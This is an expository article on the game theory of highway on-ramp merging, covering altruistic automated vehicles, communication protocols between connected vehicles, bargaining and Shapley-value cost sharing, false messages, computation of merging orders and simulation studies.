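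Wang and colleagues also describe delay as falling in steps, only at thresholds, while in the example it falls gradually between 50% and 75%. The steps come from a second version of their model, in which vehicles have different social value orientations. (In this version, an angle of 90 degrees means a weight of 1 on other people's delay, because the social cost already includes the vehicle's own delay. In Schwarting and colleagues' formula, a weight of 1 is 45 degrees.) At any penetration rate, at most one type of vehicle splits between the two lanes. While it does, the total number of vehicles staying is fixed, and so is the delay.

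In the stay-or-move-over example, the average loss has an extra flat stretch if the automated vehicles also differ in altruism. Suppose a fifth of them have an altruism weight of 0.5 and the rest a weight of 1. The average loss is 3 seconds until 50% of vehicles are automated, then falls to 2.67 seconds at 67%. It stays there until 83%, because the less altruistic automated vehicles move back into the ramp lane as human drivers become rarer. It then falls to 2.625 seconds at 94%.

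Between the flat stretches, the loss falls gradually. The same should be true in Wang and colleagues' model, because the number of vehicles of each type also changes gradually. They state that delay falls only where one type takes over from another, but in their own theorem for identical automated vehicles, delay falls throughout the range between the two thresholds. In practice, each threshold marks the start or end of a decline, and a sudden drop is unlikely.

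### How high the threshold is on a real road

The threshold depends on how many human drivers can undo what the automated vehicles do. If drivers in the example lost 6 seconds instead of 3 by moving over, every selfish driver would stay, so none could move back into the lane. Even the first automated vehicles to move over would then reduce the average loss, which would fall from 6 seconds to 5.46 if 10% of vehicles did so. Li and colleagues exclude ramps like this from their theorem.

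Holley and colleagues found that mainline vehicles rarely changed lanes near a merging vehicle, so real ramps may be closer to this case than the models suggest. If few human drivers move over, few can stop doing so, and the threshold could be far below 50%.

Drivers also refill a lane only if they notice that it has become a second or two faster. In He and colleagues' simulations, the shares took more than 5,000 seconds to settle. Drivers who pass a ramp once, in changing traffic, may adjust more slowly or not at all. If so, the first altruistic vehicles would do some good.

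If the on-ramp model is right, however, the threshold is highest at the ramps where altruism could reduce delay most. With Li and colleagues' coefficients, more than 54% of through vehicles must be altruistic at a ramp where selfish choice adds 1% to total delay, and more than 75% at a busy ramp where it adds 15%.

### When altruism does harm

Altruistic vehicles can make traffic worse if some vehicles cannot use every lane or route. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studies a mix of fully altruistic and selfish drivers choosing routes through a network. If delays rise linearly with traffic, the mix can cause up to 1.5 times the total delay of an entirely selfish population. The worst case occurs when half the drivers are altruistic, and this possible increase disappears as the altruistic share approaches 0 or 1.

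A variation on the stay-or-move-over example comes close to that limit. Suppose half the vehicles are automated and a lane rule keeps them out of the next lane, so their only alternative to staying is a detour that loses them 5.9 seconds. Human drivers can still move over and lose 3 seconds. If the automated vehicles are selfish, they all stay, the human drivers all move over, and everyone loses 3 seconds. If the automated vehicles have an altruism weight of 1, each counts staying as a loss of 6 seconds, 3 of its own and 3 of delay to others, and takes the detour instead. Human drivers then refill the ramp lane until staying there again means losing 3 seconds. The human drivers still lose 3 seconds each, the automated vehicles now lose 5.9, and the average loss has risen from 3 seconds to 4.45.

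*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) shows that raising the share of altruistic drivers never increases total delay in certain networks of roads joined end to end or side by side. The result requires that all drivers can use every path and that no part of the network produces Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone slower. A merge where every through vehicle may use either lane meets these conditions. Lane bans for automated trucks, or lanes reserved for one kind of vehicle, could violate them.

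In the detour example, the harm arises because each altruistic vehicle takes the surrounding traffic as given. A controller that moved first, like the one in Wang and colleagues' model, would account for human drivers refilling the lane and would leave its vehicles there. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, prove that if travel times are convex functions of traffic, a planner who routes the whole automated fleet without this foresight reaches the same equilibrium as altruistic vehicles that choose for themselves. They also derive conditions that determine whether altruistic vehicles on a particular network will cut total travel time, raise it or leave it unchanged.

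A worst-case guarantee can improve while actual delays stay the same. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) shows that, in simple games where each player picks one resource and delays are linear, the price of anarchy is at most (4 − 2*a*)/(3 − *a*), where *a* is the share of players who are altruists. This limit falls from 4/3 with no altruists to 1.2 with half and 1 with all. In the stay-or-move-over example, however, the price of anarchy is 1.14 at every share up to a half.

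### Who would buy a vehicle that delays its owner

An altruistic vehicle delays its owner to save strangers time. In the stay-or-move-over example with 75% of vehicles automated, an owner whose vehicle moves over loses 3 seconds but would lose only 1.5 seconds with the altruism switched off. Owners fare even worse in Wang and colleagues' weaving section. Once the automated share passes the threshold, their vehicles crowd into the lane beside the ramp, and each loses more time than it did when all vehicles were selfish. Their delay starts to fall only when there are enough of them for some to move over.

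Schwarting and colleagues suggest that the user could set the angle, and Bansal and colleagues imagine a rider who normally likes a considerate car but changes the setting when pressed for time. Many people are pressed for time at rush hour, when merges are full, so riders would probably choose their most selfish settings when altruism would help most.

A toll equal to the delay that drivers cause others makes them choose as though they had an altruism weight of 1. Brown calls this an artificial altruism and points out that it has the same weakness as real altruism. If some drivers ignore the toll, the population as a whole behaves as though it were only partly altruistic, which can cause more delay than having no toll.

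*Altruistic Autonomy* (2018) assumes that some users of automated cars will accept slower routes, to varying degrees, and gives an algorithm for finding the best routes. Later papers propose financial incentives for accepting slower routes. In *The Green Choice* (2019), a ride-hailing service sets a price for each route, so that passengers can choose between saving time and saving money. *Incentivizing Efficient Equilibria in Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2021) uses a series of questions to learn how passengers make this choice, and sets prices that reduce congestion while guaranteeing the service a minimum profit. In *Congestion Reduction via Personalized Incentives* (2022), drivers tell a central planner where they are going and receive individual offers, which cut total rush-hour travel time by up to 11% in the paper's experiments.

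These schemes concern whole journeys, where a passenger might give up several minutes, but the delays at a merge are tiny. If time is worth $20 an hour, the 1.5 seconds that an owner gives up in the stay-or-move-over example are worth less than a cent. Removing all the avoidable delay at a ramp with 1,000 through vehicles an hour would save about $2 an hour, and a payment system could easily cost more than that. The case for paying is stronger in a full lane, where one driver's hesitation can delay a queue of 300 vehicles by a total of ten minutes, worth about $3.

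Governments could instead require altruism. In Wang and colleagues' main model, the controller follows a central authority's orders, whatever the owners want. Wang and colleagues treat vehicles that respond to incentives separately, as only partly altruistic, and find that these vehicles leave some avoidable delay even at high penetration rates.

A company that runs a large fleet has a reason of its own to spread its vehicles out, because they delay one another. If one company runs 75% of the vehicles in the example and cares only about their delay, it does best by keeping a sixth of them beside the ramp and moving the rest over. Its vehicles then lose 2.875 seconds on average instead of 3. The average for all traffic falls to 2.72 seconds, three quarters of the possible reduction. A company with less than half the vehicles has no such reason, because human drivers adjust so that its vehicles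 lose 3 seconds each whatever it does.

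## Merging by agreement: messages, shared plans and compensation

An altruistic vehicle that cannot communicate still has to guess whether the other driver will go. Two connected automated vehicles (CAVs) can agree by radio on who goes first before they reach the merge. They can also follow a joint plan that neither would risk alone, and one could pay the other for waiting.

### What a message changes in the game

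In the payoff table, the two vehicles lose 2 seconds in total under "merge and yield" and 4 under "wait and keep". Suppose the merging vehicle announces that it will go. Game theorists call a message like this *cheap talk* if it binds nobody and sending it doesn't change the payoffs. It can work here because, once a mainline vehicle trusts the announcement and yields, the merging vehicle does best by going as announced.

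The mainline vehicle could just as credibly announce that it will keep its speed, and if both vehicles announce at once, the problem returns. A protocol therefore needs a rule for which announcement takes priority. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024), a preparatory study by the European telecommunications standards body, relies on traffic law. The vehicle without priority must plan a path that avoids the other, though it may ask for room. When two vehicles have an equal right to move into a gap, the first to announce its plan gets it.

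Such rules prevent conflicts and unused gaps, but they don't guarantee the social optimum. A mainline vehicle with priority still has no selfish reason to make room when asked, and if it refuses, the total loss stays at 4 seconds. It will yield only if it is altruistic, has to obey an order or gets something in return.

An enforced agreement can achieve more than an announcement. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an unenforced promise to give way has no effect because each driver gains by breaking it. At a merge, a promise to pay most needs enforcing, because the merging vehicle gains nothing by paying once it is in the gap.

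### Four classes of cooperation

SAE International, which also defines levels of driving automation, has a standard vocabulary for cooperation between vehicles. FAME's *CDA cooperation classes* (2025), a glossary entry from an EU-funded project, ranks SAE's four classes by how much cooperation each involves. The table's short descriptions are SAE's, and its merge examples are invented.

| Class | Short description | Example at a merge |
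|---|---|---|
| A, status-sharing | "Here I am, and here is what I see." | The merging vehicle broadcasts its position and speed, and those of the vehicle ahead of it |
| B, intent-sharing | "This is what I plan to do." | The merging vehicle broadcasts that it will enter the lane in 8 seconds |
| C, agreement-seeking | "Let's do this together." | The merging vehicle asks the mainline vehicle to open a gap, and the mainline vehicle accepts, refuses or proposes something else |
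| D, prescriptive | "I will do as directed." | A roadside controller orders the mainline vehicle to slow down and the merging vehicle to enter ahead of it |

Recipients don't have to act on a Class A or B message. In the example in FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2025), one automated car shares a planned lane change and another slows down to keep its distance, but the second car could have ignored the message. A person driving an ordinary car with a suitable radio can take part in both classes.

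Class C comes closest to what game theorists mean by an agreement, but it is not binding. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) allows a vehicle to depart from a plan it has accepted, and requires every vehicle to drive competently whatever the others do. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) uses a coordinated merge as its example of seeking agreement, and says that automated driving does not need such cooperation to be safe. Researchers have studied Class C relatively little, according to *A Simple Analytical Model for Predicting Cooperative Ratio* (2026).

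FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) explains that Class D rests on a prior understanding that the vehicle will obey certain commands, so the vehicle does not have to agree at the time. Class D excludes cars that people drive. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes how roadside equipment could direct a merge in this way, supported by Class A or Class C messages between the merging vehicles, and includes a test procedure for simulations and test tracks.

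ETSI's study describes in detail how a Class C merge might work. Every equipped vehicle repeatedly broadcasts its *reference trajectory*, the path it currently plans to drive. The merging vehicle can add a *requested trajectory*, a path it would prefer but that the mainline vehicle blocks. The mainline vehicle accepts by changing its own reference trajectory to leave room. An extended version adds explicit acceptances and refusals, and lets the mainline vehicle offer room without a request. Plans can still conflict when two vehicles define a safe distance differently, for instance if the merging vehicle allows a time to collision below 1 second and the mainline vehicle requires more. Every vehicle must then fall back on a safe action, typically slowing down.

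### A cooperative merge step by step

Zhu, Easa and Gao (2022), in *Merging Control Strategies of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles at Freeway On-Ramps*, reviewed 44 papers on merging control for CAVs. Many of the methods separate the choice of who goes when from the choice of how each vehicle gets there. A typical merge has four steps:

1. **Detection.** Vehicles on both roads send their positions and speeds to one another, or to a roadside unit, while they are still several hundred metres from the merge.
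2. **Merging order.** The vehicles or a controller decide the order in which everyone will pass the merge point. The simplest rule is first in, first out.
3. **Virtual platoon.** Each vehicle follows the one before it in the order. If that vehicle is on the other road, the software projects an image of it into the follower's own lane, at the same distance from the merge point, and the follower keeps its distance from the image.
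4. **Trajectory control.** Each vehicle calculates the accelerations that will bring it to the merge point at the right time and speed.

The virtual platoon turns a merge into ordinary car-following, and the gap is already open when the two roads meet. *A Cooperative Merging Control Method for Freeway Ramps* credits the idea to Uno and colleagues.

Suppose all vehicles are travelling at 25 metres a second. A mainline car, A2, will reach the merge point in 11.5 seconds, and a ramp car, B1, in 12.3. B1 is to follow A2 with a headway of 2.5 seconds, so it needs to be 62.5 metres farther from the merge point than A2, but it is only 20 metres farther. It has to drop back 42.5 metres, which means reaching the merge point in 14 seconds instead of 12.3.

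A common way to plan this is to choose the acceleration *u*(*t*) that minimises

½ ∫ *u*(*t*)² d*t*

over the time *T* until the merge, given the vehicle's position and speed at the start and end. The squared acceleration stands in for fuel use and discomfort. If the vehicle must end at its starting speed after losing *D* metres, the best acceleration starts at −6*D*/*T*² and rises in a straight line to +6*D*/*T*². B1 therefore brakes at 1.3 metres per second squared at first, eases off until its speed reaches a low of about 20.4 metres a second after 7 seconds, and then speeds up again.

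With a joint plan, the two vehicles can share the adjustment. If A2 sped up to arrive 0.85 seconds early, B1 would only need to arrive 0.85 seconds late, and its initial braking would fall to about 0.7.

### Choosing the order

Two mainline cars, A1 and A2, and two ramp cars, B1 and B2, are ready to pass the merge point at the same moment. Cars cannot overtake within their own stream. The gap between successive cars must be at least 1.5 seconds if they come from the same stream and at least 2.5 seconds if they come from different streams. Zhu and colleagues describe a method by Ding and colleagues that is also based on the idea that headways are usually longer between vehicles from different roads.

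| Order | A1's delay | A2's delay | B1's delay | B2's delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating: A1, B1, A2, B2 | 0 s | 5 s | 2.5 s | 7.5 s | 15 s |
| Grouped: A1, A2, B1, B2 | 0 s | 1.5 s | 4 s | 5.5 s | 11 s |

Every headway delays all the cars behind it, so each change of stream adds a second for every car still waiting. Alternating requires three changes of stream, compared with one for grouping. The grouped order and its mirror image, in which the ramp cars go first, tie for the best of the six possible orders.

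Grouping also raises capacity. If the streams take turns in groups of *k* cars, the average headway is 1.5 + 1/*k* seconds. The merge then carries 1,440 vehicles an hour with single cars, 1,800 with pairs and about 2,120 with groups of five. But the first car of each group has to wait for the whole group before it. One scheme that Zhu and colleagues review periodically packs mainline vehicles together to open a large gap, then releases ramp vehicles into it with a signal. The release depends entirely on mainline conditions, so the ramp queue waits however long the gap takes to form.

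The gain comes entirely from the difference between the two headways. If automated cars could follow a car from the other road as closely as one from their own, at 1.5 seconds, the total delay would be 9 seconds in any order, and the order would affect only which cars wait.

In the grouped order, B1 waits 1.5 seconds longer than it would if the streams alternated, while A2 saves 3.5 seconds and B2 saves 2. If B1 can refuse, it will, and the net saving of 4 seconds is lost. *Cooperative Merging in Mixed Traffic Based on Strategic Influence* (Choi, Shin and Seo, 2025) minimises the sum of the squared delays, which gives one long wait more weight than several short ones of the same total length. In this example the grouped order still has the lower sum, 48.5 against 87.5, so this fairer objective does not help B1.

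### Bargaining between two vehicles

Payment can make an efficient plan acceptable to everyone. In the payoff table, the mainline vehicle has priority, so without a deal the merging vehicle waits and loses 4 seconds while the mainline vehicle loses nothing. Suppose instead that the merging vehicle goes and transfers something worth 3 seconds to the mainline vehicle, which loses 2 seconds by yielding. The merging vehicle then loses 3 seconds instead of 4, and the mainline vehicle gains 1, so each is 1 second better off than under "wait and keep".

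Any payment between 2 and 4 seconds would leave both better off. The *Nash bargaining solution*, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, picks one by maximising the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. If the payment is *t*, the product is

(4 − *t*)(*t* − 2),

which is largest at *t* = 3. When the two sides can transfer value freely, the solution always splits the gain equally.

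The result depends heavily on what would happen without a deal. If the drivers would otherwise play the mixed equilibrium, losing 4 and 2 seconds on average, the payment falls to 2. If the merging vehicle would have gone anyway and the mainline vehicle would have yielded, no payment is needed. A priority rule therefore determines who has to pay whom, even if the vehicles pass in the same order either way.

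Collecting a payment for each merge could again cost more than the time is worth, but vehicles could take turns yielding instead. A car that is on the ramp as often as on the mainline loses 2 seconds per encounter on average if everyone plays "wait and keep", and 1 second if everyone plays "merge and yield". Its owner would gain from a general agreement to yield, even without payments, but drivers who rarely use busy ramps would lose from it.

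ETSI's study includes a rough measure of each vehicle's gain or loss. A vehicle can attach a *cooperation cost* to a path, from −1 for the path it would take if other vehicles fully accommodated it, to 1 for the path requiring the most effort it would accept to help another vehicle. Each manufacturer uses its own formula. Suppose two manufacturers both use a linear scale that starts at −1 for no delay, but one accepts delays of up to 4 seconds and the other up to 2.5. A 2-second delay then has a value of 0 on the first scale and 0.6 on the second. Vehicles can use these values to find others willing to cooperate, but payments would need a common unit.

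### Coalitions, the core and the Shapley value

If A2 bargains only with B1 for its place in the merging order, A2 gains 3.5 seconds and B1 loses 1.5. To split the net gain equally, A2 pays B1 the equivalent of 2.5 seconds. B2 also gains 2 seconds from this deal but pays nothing. Cooperative game theory deals with gains that a whole group produces together.

A *coalition* is a group of players who agree on a joint plan, and its value is the total saving it can secure without outside help. Here a coalition may reorder its own members as long as no outsider passes later than in the alternating order. A1 goes first in both orders, so it can be left out.

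| Coalition | What it can do | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Any one car | Nothing useful | 0 s |
| A2 and B1 | Swap places with each other | 2 s |
| A2 and B2 | Swap places with each other | 2 s |
| B1 and B2 | B1 drops behind A2, which costs B1 1.5 s and saves B2 2 s | 0.5 s |
| All three | Adopt the grouped order | 4 s |

The *core* is the set of ways to divide the total so that no coalition could do better by leaving. In this example, no share can be negative, A2 can keep at most 3.5 of the 4 seconds, and B1 and B2 can keep at most 2 each. Without payments, the shares are 3.5 for A2, −1.5 for B1 and 2 for B2. This division is outside the core because B1 would do better alone.

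Many divisions are in the core, including one in which A2 pays nothing and B2 alone compensates B1. The *Shapley value* selects a single division based on what each player contributes. The three cars are assumed to join the coalition one at a time, and each is credited with the value it adds when it joins. If B1 joins first, then B2, then A2, their credits are 0, 0.5 and 3.5 seconds. Averaging over all six joining orders gives A2 about 1.83 seconds and B1 and B2 about 1.08 each. To reach these shares, A2 pays about 1.7 seconds and B2 about 0.9, and B1 receives about 2.6.

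This division is in the core, but a Shapley division is not always. *Stable and fair benefit allocation in mixed-energy truck platooning* (2025) presents separate schemes aimed at stability and fairness for trucks that save energy by driving close together. The first shares the savings so that no group of trucks gains by leaving, taking into account whether each truck leads or follows. The second is based on the Shapley value.

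### Two merging models and how they divide the gain

Jing, Hui and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperative Game Approach to Optimal Merging Sequence and On-Ramp Merging Control*, look for the merging order and paths that minimise a single total of fuel consumption, passenger comfort and travel time for all vehicles in the control zone. They split the many-vehicle game into two-vehicle games and compare each pair's possible strategies in a payoff table. The game is cooperative because the vehicles share one objective. That objective doesn't include payments, so each vehicle keeps whatever saving or loss the plan gives it. If it counted only travel time, such a method would choose the grouped order and leave B1 worse off. That causes no difficulty where every vehicle must obey the controller, but a vehicle left worse off has no reason to take part if it is free to refuse.

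*Cooperative Decision Making of Connected Automated Vehicles at Multi-lane Merging Zone* (Hang, Lv and colleagues, 2021) does let vehicles refuse. Its main example has three connected automated vehicles: a merging vehicle, the mainline vehicle beside it, and a car in the next lane over, which the mainline vehicle might move into. Each vehicle's cost is a weighted sum of safety, comfort and efficiency. An aggressive vehicle puts 80% of the weight on efficiency, a moderate one 20% and a conservative one 10%.

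The algorithm starts with all the vehicles in one coalition, which minimises their total cost and splits it among them using the Shapley method. A vehicle leaves if its share is higher than its cost would be alone, and the remaining vehicles then plan without it. When all three vehicles were moderate, cooperation lowered each vehicle's cost and reduced the total by 0.8%. The result was different when the merging vehicle was aggressive.

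| Vehicle | Cost alone | Cost when all three cooperate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging vehicle (aggressive) | 71,527 | 72,903 | +1,376 |
| Mainline vehicle (moderate) | 68,933 | 67,071 | −1,862 |
| Car in the next lane (moderate) | 65,914 | 64,297 | −1,617 |
| Total | 206,374 | 204,271 | −2,103 |

Hang and colleagues conclude that the merging vehicle would not join the full coalition. A true Shapley division should not give this result, because it never leaves a player worse off than alone as long as cooperating never raises a group's total cost. The figures therefore seem to be the costs that each vehicle bears on the road, before any division. The other two vehicles would save a combined 3,479, two and a half times what the merging vehicle would lose, so they could compensate it and still gain. The example includes no compensation, so the group loses the saving.

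The saving is also only 1% of total cost, and it combines costs that each vehicle weights differently. A unit of cost may not be worth the same to an aggressive vehicle as to a moderate one, so it is unclear what a payment between them would consist of.

### Vehicles that cannot communicate

For years to come, most merges will involve at least one vehicle that cannot make an agreement, so one approach is to plan around whichever vehicles can help. *Cooperative control method for freeway ramp merging in mixed traffic environments* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) considers a merging CAV and the vehicles in front of and behind a gap. If the vehicle in front is connected, it can speed up, and if the one behind is connected, it can slow down, so they can open the gap together if both are connected. If neither is, only the merging vehicle adjusts. The method assumes that human drivers hold a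 constant speed, though in practice they may react to the merging vehicle.

Choi and colleagues use connected and automated vehicles (CAVs) to influence human drivers. If a CAV slows down, the driver behind it has to slow down too, and a CAV on the other road can then pass in front of that driver without guessing what the driver will do. A coordinator first chooses arrival times for all the CAVs and then calculates their accelerations. It repeats this whenever another vehicle enters the control zone, because human drivers may not react as expected.

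The method needs roadside equipment that can track every vehicle, and it assumes that messages arrive without delay or loss. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that human drivers may change lanes to escape a slowing CAV. The method also delays drivers who cannot refuse the delay or be compensated for it.

Zhan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Game-theoretic decision-making and motion control for connected and automated vehicles*, combine cooperative and non-cooperative games to choose the merging order in mixed traffic. With human drivers present, the game can have several Nash equilibria, and they use evolutionary game theory to analyse which are stable. Messages remove the ambiguity about which equilibrium will occur only for the vehicles that exchange them.

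ETSI's study suggests having connected vehicles share what their sensors detect, so that each knows about unconnected vehicles it cannot see. This makes the unconnected vehicles easier to avoid, but no more likely to yield. Zhu and colleagues warn that most studies of mixed traffic assume human drivers follow fixed rules without error, and so overestimate how willing drivers are to cooperate.

### False messages

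A faulty or hacked radio can send a false promise to yield, and a merging vehicle that relies on it will cause a conflict. Digital signatures can show that a certified device sent the message, but not that the message is true. ETSI's study proposes that the receiving vehicle check each message before its planning software uses it. In the study's lane-change example, the vehicle also waits to move over until its own sensors confirm the gap. With this sensor check, a false promise delays the merge but should not cause a collision. A false request for room can still make a mainline vehicle slow down unnecessarily.

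Sensors cannot detect whether a vehicle is exaggerating how much it would lose by waiting. If requests are free, every manufacturer has a reason to program its cars to exaggerate their urgency. Payments discourage this but create other reasons to lie. In the payoff table, the merging vehicle could claim that it would lose 3 seconds by waiting instead of 4, which would lower an equal-split payment from 3 seconds to 2.5. If the mainline vehicle also claimed that it would lose 3.5 seconds by yielding instead of 2, a deal would appear to offer no gain. The merging vehicle would then wait, and the two vehicles would miss a combined gain of 2 seconds.

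Economists have a payment rule under which neither vehicle can gain by lying on its own. The merging vehicle pays the mainline vehicle's reported cost of yielding, 2 seconds, and the mainline vehicle receives the merging vehicle's reported cost of waiting, 4 seconds. However, the road operator has to supply the missing 2 seconds, which is the whole gain from the deal. Two cars from one fleet could also cheat the operator if the merging car reported a very high cost of waiting. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, when each side's costs are private and could overlap, no voluntary scheme can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Vehicles that anyone can inspect, or a standard formula based on measurable quantities such as speed and distance, would avoid part of this problem by leaving less to report.

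### Finding out which car sent a message

A merging vehicle may receive messages from several mainline vehicles and detect several cars with its radar without knowing which message belongs to which car. Liu, Jahedinia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of Connected Vehicle Identification-Aware Mixed Traffic Freeway Cooperative Merging* that earlier work on cooperative merging assumed that a vehicle could make this match instantly. Satellite positioning is typically off by 1 to 5 metres, so they argue that matching reported positions to the radar image at a single moment is unreliable.

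On a free-flowing road, position errors matter less within one lane, because cars following 2 seconds apart at 25 metres a second are 50 metres apart. They matter more between lanes, which are about 3.5 metres apart, and in slow, dense traffic. ETSI also notes in its study that a positioning error can make the sender appear to be in the wrong lane.

Liu and colleagues use an identification system that compares the distance reported by message with the distance measured by radar, and accepts a match only if the differences look like ordinary measurement error. They assume this comparison takes 3.5 seconds. It can start only when the vehicles have a clear view of each other, which trees or signs between a ramp and the mainline often block.

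In the example of B1 and A2, if B1 spends the first 3.5 of its 14 seconds identifying A2, it has 10.5 seconds left to lose the same 42.5 metres. Its initial braking then rises from 1.3 to 2.3 metres per second squared.

Liu and colleagues simulated 200 pairs of vehicles using paths from German motorway recordings, which they adapted to create a risk of collision. The 3.5-second delay in identification raised the two vehicles' combined fuel use by 17% compared with instant identification for merges in the first part of the acceleration lane, and by 9% for merges further along. These percentages are rough because the fuel formula counts no consumption while a vehicle brakes. Cooperation was still worthwhile despite the delay. In the early merges, the merging vehicle's typical acceleration was nearly twice as high when it had to treat the mainline vehicle as human-driven and make the whole adjustment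 itself as it was with late identification.

They suggest clearing obstacles that block the view or installing roadside units that detect all vehicles and broadcast their positions and identities. They expect a roadside unit to make the delay negligible but did not simulate one. The unit would still have to match messages to cars, but it could start well before the vehicles could see each other.

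### Computing the plan in time

The number of possible merging orders grows quickly with the number of vehicles. Two cars on each road can merge in 6 orders, ten on each in 184,756, and twenty on each in about 138 billion. A controller has to choose one while the vehicles are approaching, and perhaps choose again when another vehicle arrives.

Grouping vehicles reduces the number of merging orders to compare. Zhu and colleagues describe a method by Xu and colleagues that treats vehicles closer together than a set distance as one unit, then compares all the orders of the units. If twenty cars form ten pairs, five on each road, there are only 252 orders to compare. *Decentralized Cooperative Merging of Platoons of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) treats the ordering of whole platoons as a job-shop scheduling problem, in which the merge point is like a factory machine that several jobs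 need.

Another method is *dynamic programming*, which solves each part of the problem once and reuses the result. When all the cars are ready at once, the best way to finish depends only on how many cars from each road have already passed and which road the last one came from. With ten cars on each road, there are fewer than 250 combinations of these, and with twenty there are fewer than 900. Pei and colleagues use this method and keep the order within each road fixed. Zhu and colleagues also review their work.

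Splitting the problem into small games is faster still, but it can miss the best order. Suppose a mainline car has just passed, another is 2 seconds away, and five ramp cars are ready. In a game between the mainline car and the first ramp car, the mainline car should go first, because their arrival times then add up to 6.5 seconds instead of 7.5. For all six cars, however, the total is 1 second lower if the five ramp cars go first. That saving is small and would make the mainline car wait 9 seconds, so the faster method may also be fairer.

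Wang, Deng and colleagues limit each game to the merging vehicle and the two vehicles around one gap, and search a tree of possible decisions instead of comparing them all. Hang and colleagues treat neighbouring cars with the same driving style as one player. Their algorithm took about 0.06 to 0.07 seconds per step with three to five cars.

Sharing the gain also takes computation. Calculating the Shapley value directly requires the value of every possible coalition, which means 16 values for four cars and more than a trillion for forty. *Stable and fair benefit allocation in mixed-energy truck platooning* avoids this with a formula whose computing time does not grow with the length of the platoon. The formula relies on each truck in a platoon either leading or following. A similar formula may not exist for a merge where every order produces a different pattern of delays.

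## What simulations show about coordinated and independent policies

The merging plans described so far save time in small worked examples. Researchers mostly use traffic simulators to test whether the plans still save time when hundreds of vehicles arrive each hour, because few roads carry enough connected automated vehicles (CAVs) for a full test. A simulator can also run the same hour of traffic twice and change only the driving rule, which is impossible on a real road.

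### What a fair comparison needs

Two simulation runs are comparable when they have the same road, model of human drivers, safety limits and demand (the number of vehicles per hour that want to get through). Many studies instead compare coordinated CAVs with uncoordinated human drivers, which changes several things at once.

Headways are the main problem in measuring the effect of coordination. If automated vehicles follow one another more closely and the average headway falls from 2 seconds to 1.75, capacity rises from 1,800 vehicles an hour to about 2,060, or 14%, without any coordination. Faster reactions can have a similar effect, because slow drivers leave gaps at the front of a queue. To isolate the effect of coordination, a study also needs a run in which the same automated vehicles, with the same headways and reaction times, each decide independently.

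Percentage changes in delay also depend heavily on demand. Suppose coordination raises a merge's capacity from 1,800 vehicles an hour to 1,850, a gain of about 3%. The table shows the vehicle-hours of delay that build up over one hour.

| Demand (vehicles an hour) | Delay at a capacity of 1,800 | Delay at a capacity of 1,850 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 1,900 | 50 | 25 | −50% |
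| 2,400 | 300 | 275 | −8% |

The same improvement can therefore appear as no gain, a halving or a small saving. Both of the busier cases save 25 vehicle-hours.

### Controllers that follow rules or play games

*Strategies for Coordinated Merging of Vehicles at Ramps* (2025) tests fixed rules in SUMO, an open-source simulator. A roadside unit pairs each ramp vehicle with the mainline vehicle whose arrival time at the merge is closest to its own. If the mainline vehicle has a human driver and one of its neighbours is a CAV, the unit picks the CAV instead. When both vehicles in a pair are CAVs, the mainline vehicle can either slow by the least amount that opens a safe gap or move into the next lane. The controller compares the two options by how much they change average speed near the ramp.

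Total delay was 32% lower than with uncontrolled merging, and fuel use was 6% lower. In this simulation, human drivers and CAVs follow different car-following models with different headways, so the 32% measures the effect of coordination only if the uncontrolled run had the same mix of vehicles and headways. The method also assumes that messages arrive instantly.

In 2021, Liao and colleagues tested a game-based controller for mixed traffic by linking SUMO to Unity, a video-game engine, and later studies have drawn on their work. *HCOMC* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a game with an optimiser. When the mainline vehicle is a CAV, a search algorithm chooses where the merging vehicle enters, what path it takes and how the mainline vehicle helps, optimising jointly for safety, fuel use and efficiency. A Stackelberg game handles optional lane changes on the mainline. In simulation,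 the controller beat its benchmarks on all three measures.

The simulated human drivers in that study react late and misjudge distances, while the CAVs do not. This is more realistic than most models, and Wang and colleagues point out that earlier studies expect too much cooperation from human drivers. Replacing people with CAVs would therefore improve traffic even if the CAVs followed no joint plan, so a benchmark without equally quick CAVs would exaggerate the plan's value.

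### Learning to merge

Writing rules for every situation at a merge is laborious, so many researchers have simulated vehicles learn to merge instead. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several vehicles learn at the same time by trial and error. Each vehicle's reward might add points for keeping up speed and subtract points for braking hard or getting too close to other vehicles.

The simplest approach uses *independent learners*, where each vehicle learns from its own reward and treats the others as part of its environment. This makes learning unstable, because the others are learning too. A merging vehicle may learn that mainline vehicles yield, and those vehicles may then learn to stop yielding.

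A common alternative is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, an extra program called a critic receives every vehicle's observations and actions and estimates how good each situation is. On the road, each vehicle decides from its own observations alone. Researchers can also give all the vehicles a *shared reward*, such as the negative of their total delay. No vehicle can then gain at the others' expense, but it becomes hard to work out whose action caused a good or bad result. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls this the credit assignment problem.

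The payoff table shows how independent learners can settle on a poor outcome. Suppose early collisions have taught the merging vehicle to go only one time in ten. The mainline vehicle then loses an average of 1 second by keeping its speed and 2 seconds by yielding, so it learns to keep its speed, which in turn teaches the merging vehicle never to go. They end up at "wait and keep", the worse equilibrium, where neither vehicle can do better by changing only its own action.

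A shared reward does not remove the "wait and keep" equilibrium, which persists even when each vehicle counts the other's delay as fully as its own. Both vehicles have to change together. A critic trained on cases where both change at once can estimate that the total loss would fall from 4 seconds to 2, but if each policy still adjusts only to the other's current behaviour, neither can reduce the loss by changing first.

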